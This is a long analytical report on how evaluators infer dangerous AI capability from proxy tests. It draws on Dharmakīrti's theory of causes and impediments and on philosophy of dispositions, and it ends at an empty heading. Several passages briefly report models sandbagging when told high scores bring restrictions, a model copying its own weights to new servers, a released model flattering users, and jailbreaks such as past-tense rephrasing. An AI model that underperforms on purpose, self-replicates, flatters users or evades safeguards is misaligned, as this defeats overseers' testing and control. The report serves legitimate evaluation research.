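# Inferring dangerous AI capability from enabling conditions when something may prevent the harm

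## What does it mean to say that an AI system could cause a harm?

Dangerous capability evaluations test AI models for knowledge and skills that could contribute to serious harm. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. The models tested are general-purpose, mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can write, program and work through scientific problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, lists what testers look for: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, and abilities related to manipulation, deception, AI research and unsupervised action.

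The public mostly hears the results as statements that a model "could" do something, such as help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Nobody can responsibly run the experiment that would settle such a statement, because asking volunteers to build the weapon with a model's help would create the danger being measured. Testing the model on its own can pose the same problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that for some capabilities, the evaluator might have to prompt the model to carry out parts of weapons development. A developer also wants the answer before release, when the harm has had no chance to occur.

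So evaluators give the model a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one, and infer from the result whether the model could cause the harm. To choose the proxy, they need a threat model, an account of who would do the harm, by what means and against what. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for these evaluations, points out that "dangerous capability" has no definite meaning without a threat model. The proxies it mentions include two question sets, WMDP on hazardous knowledge and GPQA on expert-level science.

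It is hard to establish how well a proxy predicts results on the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a numerical index of how similar two tasks are. The proxy would have to predict results on tasks within a set range of similarity before anyone extended a finding to less similar tasks. The paper's example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25 on fresh data, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results. That is a modest threshold, since it can leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check the prediction on the dangerous task itself.

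### Three claims that are easy to run together

A campfire shows what the inference has to cover. Fire needs fuel, air and a spark.

Dryness is an enabling condition for a wood fire, meaning that it contributes to producing the fire. But dry wood will not burn in an airtight drum, or if no spark reaches it. The wood's dryness is therefore relevant to whether there could be a fire, but it isn't enough to show that there could be one.

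If someone strikes a spark over dry wood in the open, the wood, air and spark form a complete set of conditions, meaning that together they suffice for a fire if nothing interferes. We can then fairly say that the fire-lighter's equipment is capable of starting a fire. Capability, or competence, means being able to produce an outcome, whether or not it ever comes about.

Then a shower puts out the spark before the wood has caught. The logs are still dry, there is plenty of air, somebody did strike a spark, and there is no fire. The rain is an impediment, something that can stop the outcome although the enabling conditions are present. To claim that the fire would occur is to claim that no impediment gets in the way, and the weather decides that, whatever the quality of the wood. (Had it rained all night, the wood would be wet. An enabling condition would then be missing, which is a different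 reason for there being no fire.)

Reports about AI make three kinds of claims about harm. "The model answers questions about dangerous viruses" states an enabling condition. "The model, or someone using it, is able to produce a dangerous virus" states a competence. "Release of the model would lead to an attack" forecasts that the harm would occur, which depends on much more than the model. Each of the first two claims can be true while the next is false, so all three need their own evidence. For the most extreme outcomes, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path, and that exceptional performance on a cognitive task does not prove that the path is complete.

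The literature on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly, distinguishes the claims better than most. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a scenario would require three factors, namely AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and deployment that gives the systems access and opportunity. Capability alone is not sufficient on this account. The systems would also have to combine several capabilities, such as evading oversight, planning over long periods and resisting countermeasures. Laboratory results so far cover only parts of this combination. In one study a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers, but as of early 2026 models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, which they would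 need to self-replicate. Casper and Mindermann therefore interpret these experiments as early evidence about component capabilities, and not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control.

The terms "hazard" and "risk" also help to separate a forecast of harm from a claim of competence. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A finding of competence can establish a hazard, but it does not supply the probability of harm needed to assess the risk.

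### Who or what has the competence

A competence always belongs to something, its bearer, but a sentence such as "the model can break into networks" often doesn't make clear what the bearer is. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what something, a human or an AI system, can do "in specific conditions", so whether a system has a capability depends on the conditions as well as on the system.

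On its own, a language model takes in text (often images too) and returns text. It may describe how to search a network for weaknesses, but it cannot send messages to that network. Evaluators therefore often test a model inside a scaffold, additional software that lets it run programs, look things up or keep notes. In the simplest case, a model that gets long multiplications wrong may get them right once the scaffold passes the figures to a calculator, so an accurate claim about whether the model can multiply has to specify whether it has the calculator.

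For many harms, the capability that matters is that of a person using the model, who has hands, money and perhaps a laboratory. But that person may have been able to cause the harm without the model. If a trained chemist completes a synthesis with a chatbot open on the bench, the chatbot may have contributed nothing. To find out, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. An uplift study compares people who have access to the model with people who have an ordinary alternative, such as internet search.

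Whether an AI system could cause a harm can depend on what counts as the system, which is partly a matter of choice. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. One can count the filter as part of the AI system, or count only the language model as the system and treat the filter as a control placed around it. A company may then truthfully say that its product cannot answer such questions, while a critic is also right that the model inside it can. What the model can do without the filter becomes the important question if a thief copies the model or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers), because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

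Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, adopt a still broader definition of an AI system, which includes the databases it draws on and certain kinds of prompt. On that definition, an operator who connects a new database has made a new system, and old test results may no longer apply to it. Casper and Mindermann want evaluation reports to document the version of the system, its environment, the task, the criteria for success, the elicitation procedure (how testers tried to get the model's best performance) and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. Without these details, a reader cannot tell which system's competence a score measures.

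### Where the impediments lie

An impediment can be part of the model itself. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still have the knowledge needed to answer fully. In one large competition, which Casper and Mindermann cite, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safety guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around the training. Some evaluators therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusals and so reveal more of what the model can do. Sandbagging, when a model scores below its real ability, is a subtler impediment of this kind. Experimenters have produced it by telling models that high scores would lead to restrictions.

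Other impediments come from the test set-up. The evaluator may have withheld a tool the task needs, or stopped the run after too few steps to save money on computing time. Bengio and colleagues note that in red-teaming, where testers act as attackers, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change the outcome. A determined user with a larger budget would not face these obstacles.

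The user's lack of skill is a third obstacle. Correct laboratory instructions are of little help to someone who cannot carry them out or cannot tell when a step has failed. This obstacle depends on the user, and a professional virologist working with the same model would not face it. Warnings about biological misuse therefore usually specify novices, and leaving out that word changes whom the claim is about.

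Finally, obstacles outside the AI system can prevent the harm. An attacker may need reagents that governments control, or synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. Cloud providers check identities, and defenders fix the flaws that an intruder hoped to use. When the AI system is itself the actor, the obstacles it faces depend largely on what people have connected it to. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic factors, its capabilities and tendencies, from extrinsic ones: its deployment context, its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what it has authority to do with them). If an agent has access to a bank's software but no authority to approve payments, its operator could remove that obstacle in a minute.

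Where an impediment is located determines how long it will last and whom it will stop. A small test budget protects nobody after release. Trained refusal works until someone finds a way round it or retrains the model, which is easiest when the weights are public. Screening of DNA orders impedes every customer of the firms that do it, whichever model the customer consulted, but the AI developer cannot ensure that it continues. A report that a model failed is therefore incomplete unless it identifies what stopped the model. If the cause was a missing tool, the failure is almost no evidence about what the model could do for a user who has the tool.

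### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. A camper who carries matches through a dry forest but never lights one has the capability to start a fire but no propensity to do so. If we know only that he has matches, we cannot say how likely a fire is.

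Capability and tendency are difficult to separate in practice because evaluators observe only performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully manifesting it. Tendencies affect which competences become manifest. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. The paper also introduces benchmarks for four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of offering opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capability profiles, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance. When one system performs worse than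 another, part of the difference may therefore be due to its tendencies rather than its capabilities.

Tendencies are also modelled differently from capabilities. A standard capability model compares one ability with one difficulty, and more ability never makes performance worse. The model for a tendency gives each task an interval with a lower and an upper bound because, for example, either too little or too much caution can spoil a piece of work. The standard capability model is a special case of this one.

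Evaluators can also hold capability fixed and measure the tendency alone. *PropensityBench* (2025) does this by giving an AI agent simulated tools that supply dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself). The evaluators then put the agent under controlled pressure and measure how often it crosses a safety boundary. This can show whether a model with no hacking skill would call a hacking tool if it had one, but not whether the model could do the hacking unaided.

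Which of a model's tendencies matters depends on the kind of harm. When a person tries to misuse a model, the intention comes from the person, and the model's tendency to refuse is an obstacle to the harm. If a model acts harmfully without being asked, its own propensity to do so is one of the causes, and a capability test doesn't measure that propensity.

### Ruling in and ruling out

Evaluators rule in a competence when they conclude from evidence that it is present, and rule it out when they conclude that it is absent. They find ruling in much easier. If a model with a given set of tools completes a task without having seen the answer or exploited a fault in the scoring, then that model with those tools can do that task, at least some of the time. But the task is a proxy for the dangerous one, and concluding that the model can also do the dangerous task requires a further inference, which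 could be wrong.

Failure is weaker evidence, because any of the impediments above could explain it. Casper and Mindermann write that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how bad a model's behaviour could get. In their example, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly missed how far GPT-4o would go in flattering its users, and the released model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm. They conclude that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. This conclusion is persuasive for models that already do well on related tasks, which are the ones evaluators are asked to judge, but it is too broad if it also covers systems such as spam filters, which nobody suspects of being able to design a virus.

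Developers now often say that they "cannot rule out" a capability, a claim that falls between the two. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all issued warnings of this sort in 2025. The phrase means that tests failed to exclude the capability, not that the model has it or that the concern is merely hypothetical. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the developer's capability thresholds, the levels of competence at which it has said it will require stronger safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

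## What follows when all the causes of an effect are present?

Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist logician, argued that from a complete set of causes we can infer only that the set is capable of producing its effect, because something could prevent the effect before it arises. Dry wood, air and a spark therefore show that there could be a fire, but not that there will be one.

Dharmakīrti makes the argument in two verses of the *Pramāṇavārttika*, his longest work on how people acquire knowledge. He wrote its four chapters in verse and added a prose commentary to only one, the chapter on the inferences people draw to increase their own knowledge. Hayes and Gillon translated the opening of that chapter and explained it passage by passage in *Introduction to Dharmakirti's Theory of Inference as Presented in Pramāṇavārttika Svopajñavṛtti 1–10* (1991). The two verses are numbers 7 and 8 in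 Raniero Gnoli's edition (9 and 10 in some others).

### Why causes are poor evidence for their effects

For Dharmakīrti, one property is evidence for another only if everything that has the first also has the second. If H is the evidence, S is the property to establish and p is the thing in question, the inference is that everything that is H is S, p is H, and therefore p is S. The inference fails if even one H is not S.

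He recognises three kinds of evidence. An effect can be evidence of its cause, as smoke is of fire. A thing's nature can be evidence of whatever comes with that nature, as being an oak is evidence of being a tree. And failure to observe something can be evidence that it is absent, under conditions discussed below.

Causes are not on the list because they are "erratic concerning their effects", in Hayes and Gillon's translation. In one of Dharmakīrti's examples of a bad inference, someone concludes from the presence of firewood that there is no feeling of cold. A fire would justify that conclusion, but firewood alone does not, even though it is one of the causes of a fire.

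But people reason from causes to effects all the time, and rival schools of logic endorsed the practice. Dharmakīrti therefore had to explain what someone who knows that all the causes are present is entitled to conclude, and which of his three kinds of evidence supports that conclusion.

### Fitness, but not the effect

Suppose a gardener has put a sound seed in warm soil, with enough water and air to last until it sprouts. The seed and its surroundings are now fit to produce a sprout. Dharmakīrti's rule is that a thing's nature is evidence for whatever requires nothing beyond the thing itself. The fitness (*yogyatā*) of a complete set of causes requires nothing beyond the set, so anyone who knows that the set is complete can infer that it is fit. Hayes and Gillon translate his term for this fitness as a "virtual natural property" of the set.

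In verse 7, Dharmakīrti writes of inferring "the arising of an effect", which could suggest the stronger conclusion that the effect will arise. Steinkellner shows in *Dharmakirti on the Inference of Effect* that Dharmakīrti narrows the phrase in his prose commentary, restating it first as the possibility that the effect arises and then as the causes' fitness to produce it. Steinkellner takes these to be the same fact, described first in terms of the effect and then in terms of the causes.

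In verse 8 Dharmakīrti explains why we can't also infer the effect. Even when all the causes are present, their powers have to mature through a series of phases, each arising from the one before, and this takes time. The seed has to swell and put out a root before there is a shoot. In the meantime an impediment (*pratibandha*) may occur, such as a bird eating the seed. The commentator Manorathanandin gives the example of a mantra, a sacred formula that could stop the process.

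The possibility of a bird does not undermine the inference to fitness in the same way. Sprouting depends on the bird staying away for several days. The fitness of the planted seed depends only on what is already in the ground. (Whether something keeps an ability while an obstacle is actually blocking it is a further question, which modern philosophers of ability dispute.)

### Clouds and rain

Two rival schools, Nyāya and Sāṃkhya, accepted inference from cause to effect as a regular type of reasoning. Their stock example was inferring coming rain from rising clouds. Steinkellner identifies two versions of this inference. Pakṣilasvāmin, of the Nyāya school, said that one infers an effect from its cause. Vṛṣagaṇa, a Sāṃkhya teacher, said that on observing a complete cause one knows that the effect is about to arise. Dharmakīrti's terms are very close to Vṛṣagaṇa's, and Steinkellner thinks it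 most plausible that Dharmakīrti adopted Vṛṣagaṇa's version, gave it the weaker meaning of fitness, and rejected Pakṣilasvāmin's.

The objection about impediments that Dharmakīrti discusses also appears in the *Yuktidīpikā*, an old commentary on a Sāṃkhya text, where an objector remarks that clouds don't always cause rain because wind, for example, may prevent it. Steinkellner considers the argument too general to belong to any one author. Dharmakīrti's treatment is distinctive because it explains what we can still conclude when the objection succeeds.

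The *Yuktidīpikā* also contains the reply that we may infer the effect when we see that the cause's power has the support of the other powers it needs and that nothing opposes it. This reply is sensible, but it concedes the point at issue, because we now have to establish an extra premise, that nothing opposes the cause's power.

Jayanta, a later Nyāya philosopher, made a more ambitious reply. Shah, in *Indian Logic Part 02*, describes the Buddhist side of the dispute as a series of retreats. Buddhists first objected that the inference needed all the causes, not just one or two. When their opponents granted this, the Buddhists objected that something might still prevent the effect, so one could infer only a capacity. Finally, they said that inferring a capacity was really an inference from a thing's nature. Shah finds these objections flimsy. Jayanta's version of the inference, as *Indian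 Logic* reports it, is that these clouds will produce rain because they have the features that cause rain. Shah thinks the underlying point is that an inference needs only an invariable connection, whichever way the causation runs.

This is logically correct, and Dharmakīrti's own standard of evidence implies it. But it helps Jayanta only if some visible feature of clouds is always followed by rain, and a wind that rises later can disperse clouds of any appearance. Jayanta also makes the reverse inference, from a flooded river to rain upstream, and Shah notes that the Buddhists did not object to this type of inference. Jayanta answers the objection that rivers flood for other reasons by saying that floodwater has distinguishing marks after recent rain. That reply is much stronger, because later events cannot prevent rain that has already fallen.

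Dharmakīrti allowed that we can infer something about rain from agitated ants and fish. On his account, whatever disturbs them is also a cause of the rain, so their agitation is evidence that this cause is present, but it doesn't give knowledge of the future rain. Hayes and Gillon make a similar point about an apple. Its fine colour is evidence of causes that could also produce sweetness, but the apple may still turn out bitter.

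A farmer can still reasonably bring in the hay when the sky darkens. Dharmakīrti's argument is about certain knowledge, and clouds can make rain likely without making it certain. But to estimate how likely rain is, the farmer has to know how often the wind disperses such clouds, and can't learn that just by looking at them.

### Four inferences

Dharmakīrti also considered what we may conclude when a cause or an effect is absent. Together with the two inferences above, this gives four cases.

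| What we know | What we want to conclude | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the causes are present | The set is fit to produce the effect | Yes | Fitness depends on nothing outside the set |
| All the causes are present | The effect will occur | No | An impediment may intervene |
| A cause that the effect requires is absent | The effect is absent | Yes | Without fire there is no smoke |
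| The effect is absent | The causes are absent | No | The causes may be present but impeded |

The two failures are closely related. If complete causes always produced their effect, a missing effect would always show that the causes were incomplete. But if an impediment can block the effect, complete causes don't guarantee it, and its absence doesn't show that a cause was missing.

In another work, the *Nyāyabindu*, Dharmakīrti reasons that if there is no smoke here, there are no causes of smoke here "whose potentials are unimpeded". He rejects the claim that an effect occurs whenever all its causes are present, but his example relies on a weaker claim, that the effect occurs when all its causes are present and nothing impedes them. So if there is no smoke, either a cause was missing or something interfered, but we can't tell which from the absence of smoke alone.

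The inference from an absent cause to an absent effect is more secure, but it holds only if the effect depends on the cause. Gillon and Hayes (2008), in *Dharmakīrti on the role of causation in inference*, translate a later verse in which Dharmakīrti asks whether a man who owns no horses must also own no cattle. He need not, because owning cattle does not depend on owning horses.

This requirement is harder to meet when an effect can come about in several ways. A burglar without a key can still get in through an open window. Dharmakīrti argued that one effect cannot have alternative complete sets of causes. Yet he also allowed that people may speak from passion or from compassion, and Gillon and Hayes conclude that he never resolved the difficulty. The safe form of the inference therefore applies only to a cause that every route to the effect requires.

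The other requirement concerns how we know that the cause is absent. Failing to observe something establishes its absence only if we would observe it if it were there. We can look at a bare floor and know that there is no water jug on it. Hayes and Gillon add the example of a reader who can see that there is no crocodile in their lap. But we can't conclude from not seeing distant things that they don't exist, or from never perceiving other people's thoughts that they have none. Nor can someone rule out an odourless gas in a room because they smell nothing.

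### When some of the causes are missing

In verse 11 Dharmakīrti discusses incomplete causes. His example is the argument that whoever has a body has passion. A body, senses and an intellect are among the causes of passion, but on the Buddhist account passion also requires a fondness for oneself and one's possessions, which comes from disordered thinking. A Buddha has a body but lacks this fondness, and so has no passion.

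The argument from a body fails in a more basic way than the argument from clouds. Dharmakīrti states explicitly in his commentary that we cannot infer even the causes' fitness unless all of them are present. With only some of the causes, we can't say that the effect will occur, or even that it could. Gillon and Hayes give the example of a person who strikes a match in a room full of methane and causes an explosion. Someone who knows only that a person is striking a match cannot infer an explosion, even though we would naturally name the match as the cause, because an explosion also requires a flammable gas and oxygen.

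We also can't infer that everyone with a body has passion just because everyone we have met does. Dharmakīrti compares this inference to judging a whole pot of rice by a few grains, when some of the rice may still be hard even if most of it is cooked.

The inference from a complete set of causes to fitness is valid, but its premise, that the set is complete, may be the hardest part to establish. Dharmakīrti's critics doubt that we can know this. *Reverberations of Dharmakirti's Philosophy* quotes Tom Tillemans, who says that people cannot know for certain that they have picked out the true cause from the many other things in the background. A condition that nobody has noticed may be producing the effect. If so, we could assemble everything on our list and still have a set that isn't fit.

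### What does "complete" mean?

The argument also has an internal difficulty. Buddhists held that things are momentary, so a set of causes is a succession of phases, and it is unclear at which phase the set is complete.

Strictly, the causes are complete only in the last phase before the effect, since until then they still have to mature. But an inference from that phase is useless because, as Steinkellner points out, the effect would be visible before anybody had finished drawing the conclusion. Jayanta also knew a version of this objection, in which the effect already exists by the time the inference is made. If "complete" refers to an earlier phase, the causes still have to change before they can produce anything, and it is unclear why we should call them fit.

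Steinkellner takes Dharmakīrti to mean the continuum (*santāna*) of the causes, the whole developing series rather than its last moment. He finds stricter formulations about the last phase only in Dharmakīrti's later works. On this reading, a set of causes is complete when it needs nothing more from outside, though it still needs time. Each phase supplies what the next one requires. The set that includes the planted seed is complete if the soil holds enough water for all of the seed's growth. If the gardener will have to water it again, the set is not yet complete, and we can't yet infer its fitness.

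This answer gives "complete" a workable meaning, but it raises the question of whether the absence of impediments counts as one of the causes. If it does, a complete set always produces its effect, so verse 8 is mistaken, and nobody could know that the set was complete until the danger had passed. Dharmakīrti plainly does not count it, and his choice has a practical advantage because people can check the other causes in advance. On Monday, a gardener can examine the seed, soil and water, but cannot yet know whether birds will stay away for the rest of the week.

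The choice seems to conflict with a definition that Gillon and Hayes quote from his *Hetubindu*, under which an effect exists if its cause exists and does not exist if its cause does not. Taken alone, this definition would let us infer an effect from its causes. The two are consistent if the definition concerns the last phase, when nothing has time to intervene, and verse 8 concerns the series leading up to it. This reading is plausible because the *Hetubindu* is one of the later works in which Steinkellner finds the stricter usage.

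### When nothing stands in the way

Steinkellner argues that the effect itself can be inferred once we know that all its causes are present and nothing impedes them. He finds the reason for this extension in Dharmakīrti's religious thought. In another chapter of the *Pramāṇavārttika*, Dharmakīrti presents the Buddha's qualities as a chain in which each causes the next. If each gave only fitness for the next, nobody could be confident that the path led to Buddhahood. But he also writes that compassion grows from its own seed until it becomes part of a person's innate nature, unless opposing forces impede it.

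Steinkellner acknowledges that this is a reconstruction. He found no place where Dharmakīrti says he designed the argument of verses 7 and 8 for this purpose, though he considers the connection evident. Hayes and Gillon also see a religious concern behind the passage, namely whether one can know that unwholesome states of mind will lead to sorrow. They stop at the negative result that the effect is never certain, because an unpredicted impediment is always possible.

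Steinkellner's extension is logically sound, since "if C and not I, then E" does yield E when C is true and I is false. But it is hard to show that I is false, meaning that nothing impedes the effect. Buddhist teaching identifies the forces that oppose compassion, and a practitioner can work to remove them, but a gardener has no complete list of what might happen to a seed. Dharmakīrti's rule about absence also applies to impediments, so we can rule out only those we would notice if they were present. To make a prediction, we have to rule them out over a period that is still in the future.

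### Applied to AI evaluations

This report applies the argument to capability evaluations, which neither Dharmakīrti nor the interpreters above propose. Suppose the harm is an attack with a biological weapon, and the competence in question is that of a novice using a particular model. If evaluators could establish that this person has all the knowledge, practical skill, equipment and materials required, they could infer that the person is able to produce the weapon, but not that an attack will occur. Usually they establish much less. A high score on questions about viruses covers only some of the required conditions, like the match without the methane, so it doesn't support even the claim of competence. Evaluators can rule out the competence if their tests don't find a condition that every route requires and would have found it if it were present. Tests for bottlenecks rely on this reasoning.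 A failed test can have more than one explanation, and so can a year without an attack. It could mean that nobody was able to carry one out, or that people who were able met an impediment or never tried.

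## Does a system still have an ability that something stops it from using?

A planted seed is fit to sprout, in Dharmakīrti's sense, even though a bird may eat it tomorrow. The bird is a future obstacle, but AI evaluators more often face obstacles that are already in place, such as a model's training to refuse dangerous requests or a filter that blocks its answers. If something always stops a model from giving instructions for a weapon, is the model still able to give them? Philosophers have long debated such questions, using examples such as fragile glasses, poisons and people tied to chairs.

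### The simple conditional analysis

One natural answer is that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. G. E. Moore proposed a version in 1912 with "choose" instead of "try". *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) explains that later philosophers largely settled on "try", partly because people do some things without choosing to. Glasses and poisons don't try to do anything, but they have dispositions, which are properties that concern how a thing would respond to some trigger. On the parallel analysis, which philosophers call the simple conditional analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when someone hit it. This explains how a glass can be fragile for fifty years without ever breaking.

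If the glass is wrapped in thick packing, it won't break when someone hits it, but it seems as fragile as before. This is a problem for the analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces this kind of example partly to Mark Johnston, who called the packing a masker, or mask. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) calls such things antidotes. Someone who has taken an antidote can swallow a deadly poison and live, even though the poison is unchanged.

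C. B. Martin found another kind of case, which he called a fink. A fink removes a disposition as soon as something triggers it. Martin imagined a device that senses when a conductor touches a live wire and immediately disconnects the wire from its generator. The wire is live, meaning that it is disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it, but the device would always prevent it from doing so. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that a fast circuit-breaker is a real device of much the same kind. Martin's device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live when a conductor touches it. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, the wire would conduct a current" is then true of a wire that lacks the disposition.

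Either kind of interference can stop campfire wood from burning. Rain that puts out the spark but leaves the logs dry is a mask. *Unfinkable dispositions* describes someone who soaks a flammable object when a flame reaches it, before it can ignite. This is a fink, because the soaked object is no longer flammable.

### A repair that leaves out masks

Lewis kept the conditional but added a reference to the thing's intrinsic properties, meaning those it has whatever its surroundings. On his analysis, the glass is fragile if it has an intrinsic property, presumably its microstructure, that would combine with a blow to make it break if someone hit it and it kept that property for long enough.

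This deals with finks. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who will protect his favourite glass with a spell the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would survive only because it would lose the structure that makes it fragile. If it kept that structure when struck, it would break, so it is fragile now. The wire that becomes live when touched has no suitable property before that, so it is not live until it is touched.

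The requirement that the property be intrinsic also determines which person or thing has the disposition. In another of Lewis's examples, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but the disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother.

The repair does not deal with masks. A glass in packing keeps its structure when someone hits it and still doesn't break. Lewis thought we might only need a more careful definition, such as that a poison is something that kills if swallowed without its antidote. Bird has two objections to writing the antidotes into the definition. First, dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but not to cobra venom. If "poisonous" means deadly in the absence of every antidote to any poison, we can't use the word to explain why a cobra's bite killed a man who had taken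 dimercaprol. Second, nobody could complete the list of antidotes.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it is disposed only to break when struck without the packing. But a glass with no packing is disposed to break when struck, so on their view two internally identical glasses can have different dispositions. The argument over whether a company's filtered chatbot "can" answer questions about biological weapons has the same structure.

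### General and specific abilities

Distinguishing two kinds of ability resolves much of this disagreement. Kittle discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. Ben has the general ability to swim but lacks the specific ability to swim here and now, which helps explain why he isn't responsible for failing to save the child. J. L. Austin similarly noticed that "he can" sometimes means that a person has the ability, sometimes the opportunity, and sometimes both.

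Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, treats this distinction as a test that any adequate theory of ability must pass. Her own theory is that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. On this view, Ben's two abilities differ in which situations count. When he intends to swim, he nearly always succeeds in ordinary situations but never when he is tied to a chair. Jaster remarks that some people can do a handstand but very few can do one drunk, so the answer to whether someone can do something can depend on how we describe the situation.

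Proportions suit language models, which usually pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The simple analysis and Lewis's repair both define a disposition by what a thing would do, as if only one outcome were possible. *Minkish dispositions* argues that familiar things often have dispositions that they might not display when triggered, and that these cases refute both analyses.

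### Queries, success and background conditions

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this literature to machine learning. They start with the choices an evaluator has to make before testing anything, using the example of whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

To test whether Kevin has the ability, we hand him some vases. Each vase is a query, an occasion for him to show the ability. The success condition is that his verdict matches what we already know about the vase. Everything else about the test is a background condition, such as the lighting, how long he gets, and whether he may pick the vase up. For a model that adds two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and success is giving their sum. The wording is a background condition, because "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" are the same query.

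The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin choose the central mathematical function, which takes a sequence of text fragments and scores every possible next fragment. Their background conditions are the software that splits the text, the method for picking the next fragment, any hidden instructions from the developer and any filters. They regard this choice as largely a convention. Evaluators can count whatever they hold fixed in all their tests as part of the model, and sufficiently complex scaffolding makes a new model.

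A test has construct validity if it measures the ability we want to know about. Kevin's success with Yuan vases is evidence about his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. Construct validity includes ecological validity, which requires the test to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. If users will mostly submit reviews of romantic comedies, a test of whether the model can recognise a favourable review should include plenty of those. Proxy tasks for dangerous capabilities are weak on both counts, because the evaluator has deliberately removed what makes the real task dangerous. Harding and Sharadin include the synthesis of new pathogens among the capabilities that seem unsuited to any benchmark (a ready-made set of queries with a scoring rule).

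### Success by coincidence

Even when the queries are valid, one correct answer is weak evidence of an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every fragment of text at random. It could print any answer a language model gives by chance, yet it has almost no abilities. Evidence of an ability therefore has to include reliable success over a range of queries.

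A single failure is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, because a system can be competent at a task and still perform it badly. Cognitive scientists take this distinction between competence and performance from Noam Chomsky. Someone who is good at judging vases keeps that skill when the light is too poor to use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

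These points suggest that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and think that most practitioners work with it. On this analysis, a model can add if it adds well when told to work step by step, even if it adds badly when asked directly.

They reject the orthodox analysis because even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may identify the forged vases because he has memorised the labels of these particular vases, or because he is separating battered vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries in this collection happen to be the battered ones. Similarly, if a user tells a model to reply "57" whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

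BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed that three simple shortcuts could largely explain the scores, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples they wrote in which the shortcuts lead to wrong answers. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about causes and effects, so its correct answers were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

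### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin respond by bringing back the conditional. On their analysis, a model is able to do something if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across queries when its output is best explained as directed at doing that thing. They call producing such output "trying", but they don't mean that the model wants or intends anything. They assume that current models are not agents, but their account would still apply if that were wrong.

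They also offer a test of whether an output counts as an attempt. If a model is attempting addition, its answer should change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does. If we replace 23 with 24, it should give 58. If we replace the plus sign with the word "plus", it should still give 57. A model following the instruction to reply "57" fails the test because its answer doesn't depend on the numbers. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might answer 57 by chance, but it would probably give a different answer if only the wording changed.

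To apply the account, an evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions and discards the outputs that are not attempts. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. An attempt can still fail, so discarding the other outputs doesn't guarantee a good score. If two models do best under different conditions, a fair comparison should give each its own best prompt.

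The objection from coincidence has less force for dangerous abilities. Harding and Sharadin grant that an auctioneer could usefully employ Kevin if he only ever came across vases he had memorised. He would have the specific ability the job requires without the general one. Similarly, a model that recites a memorised recipe for a poison hasn't shown that it can design poisons, but the recipe is just as useful to someone who wants that poison.

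### Does the impediment hide an ability?

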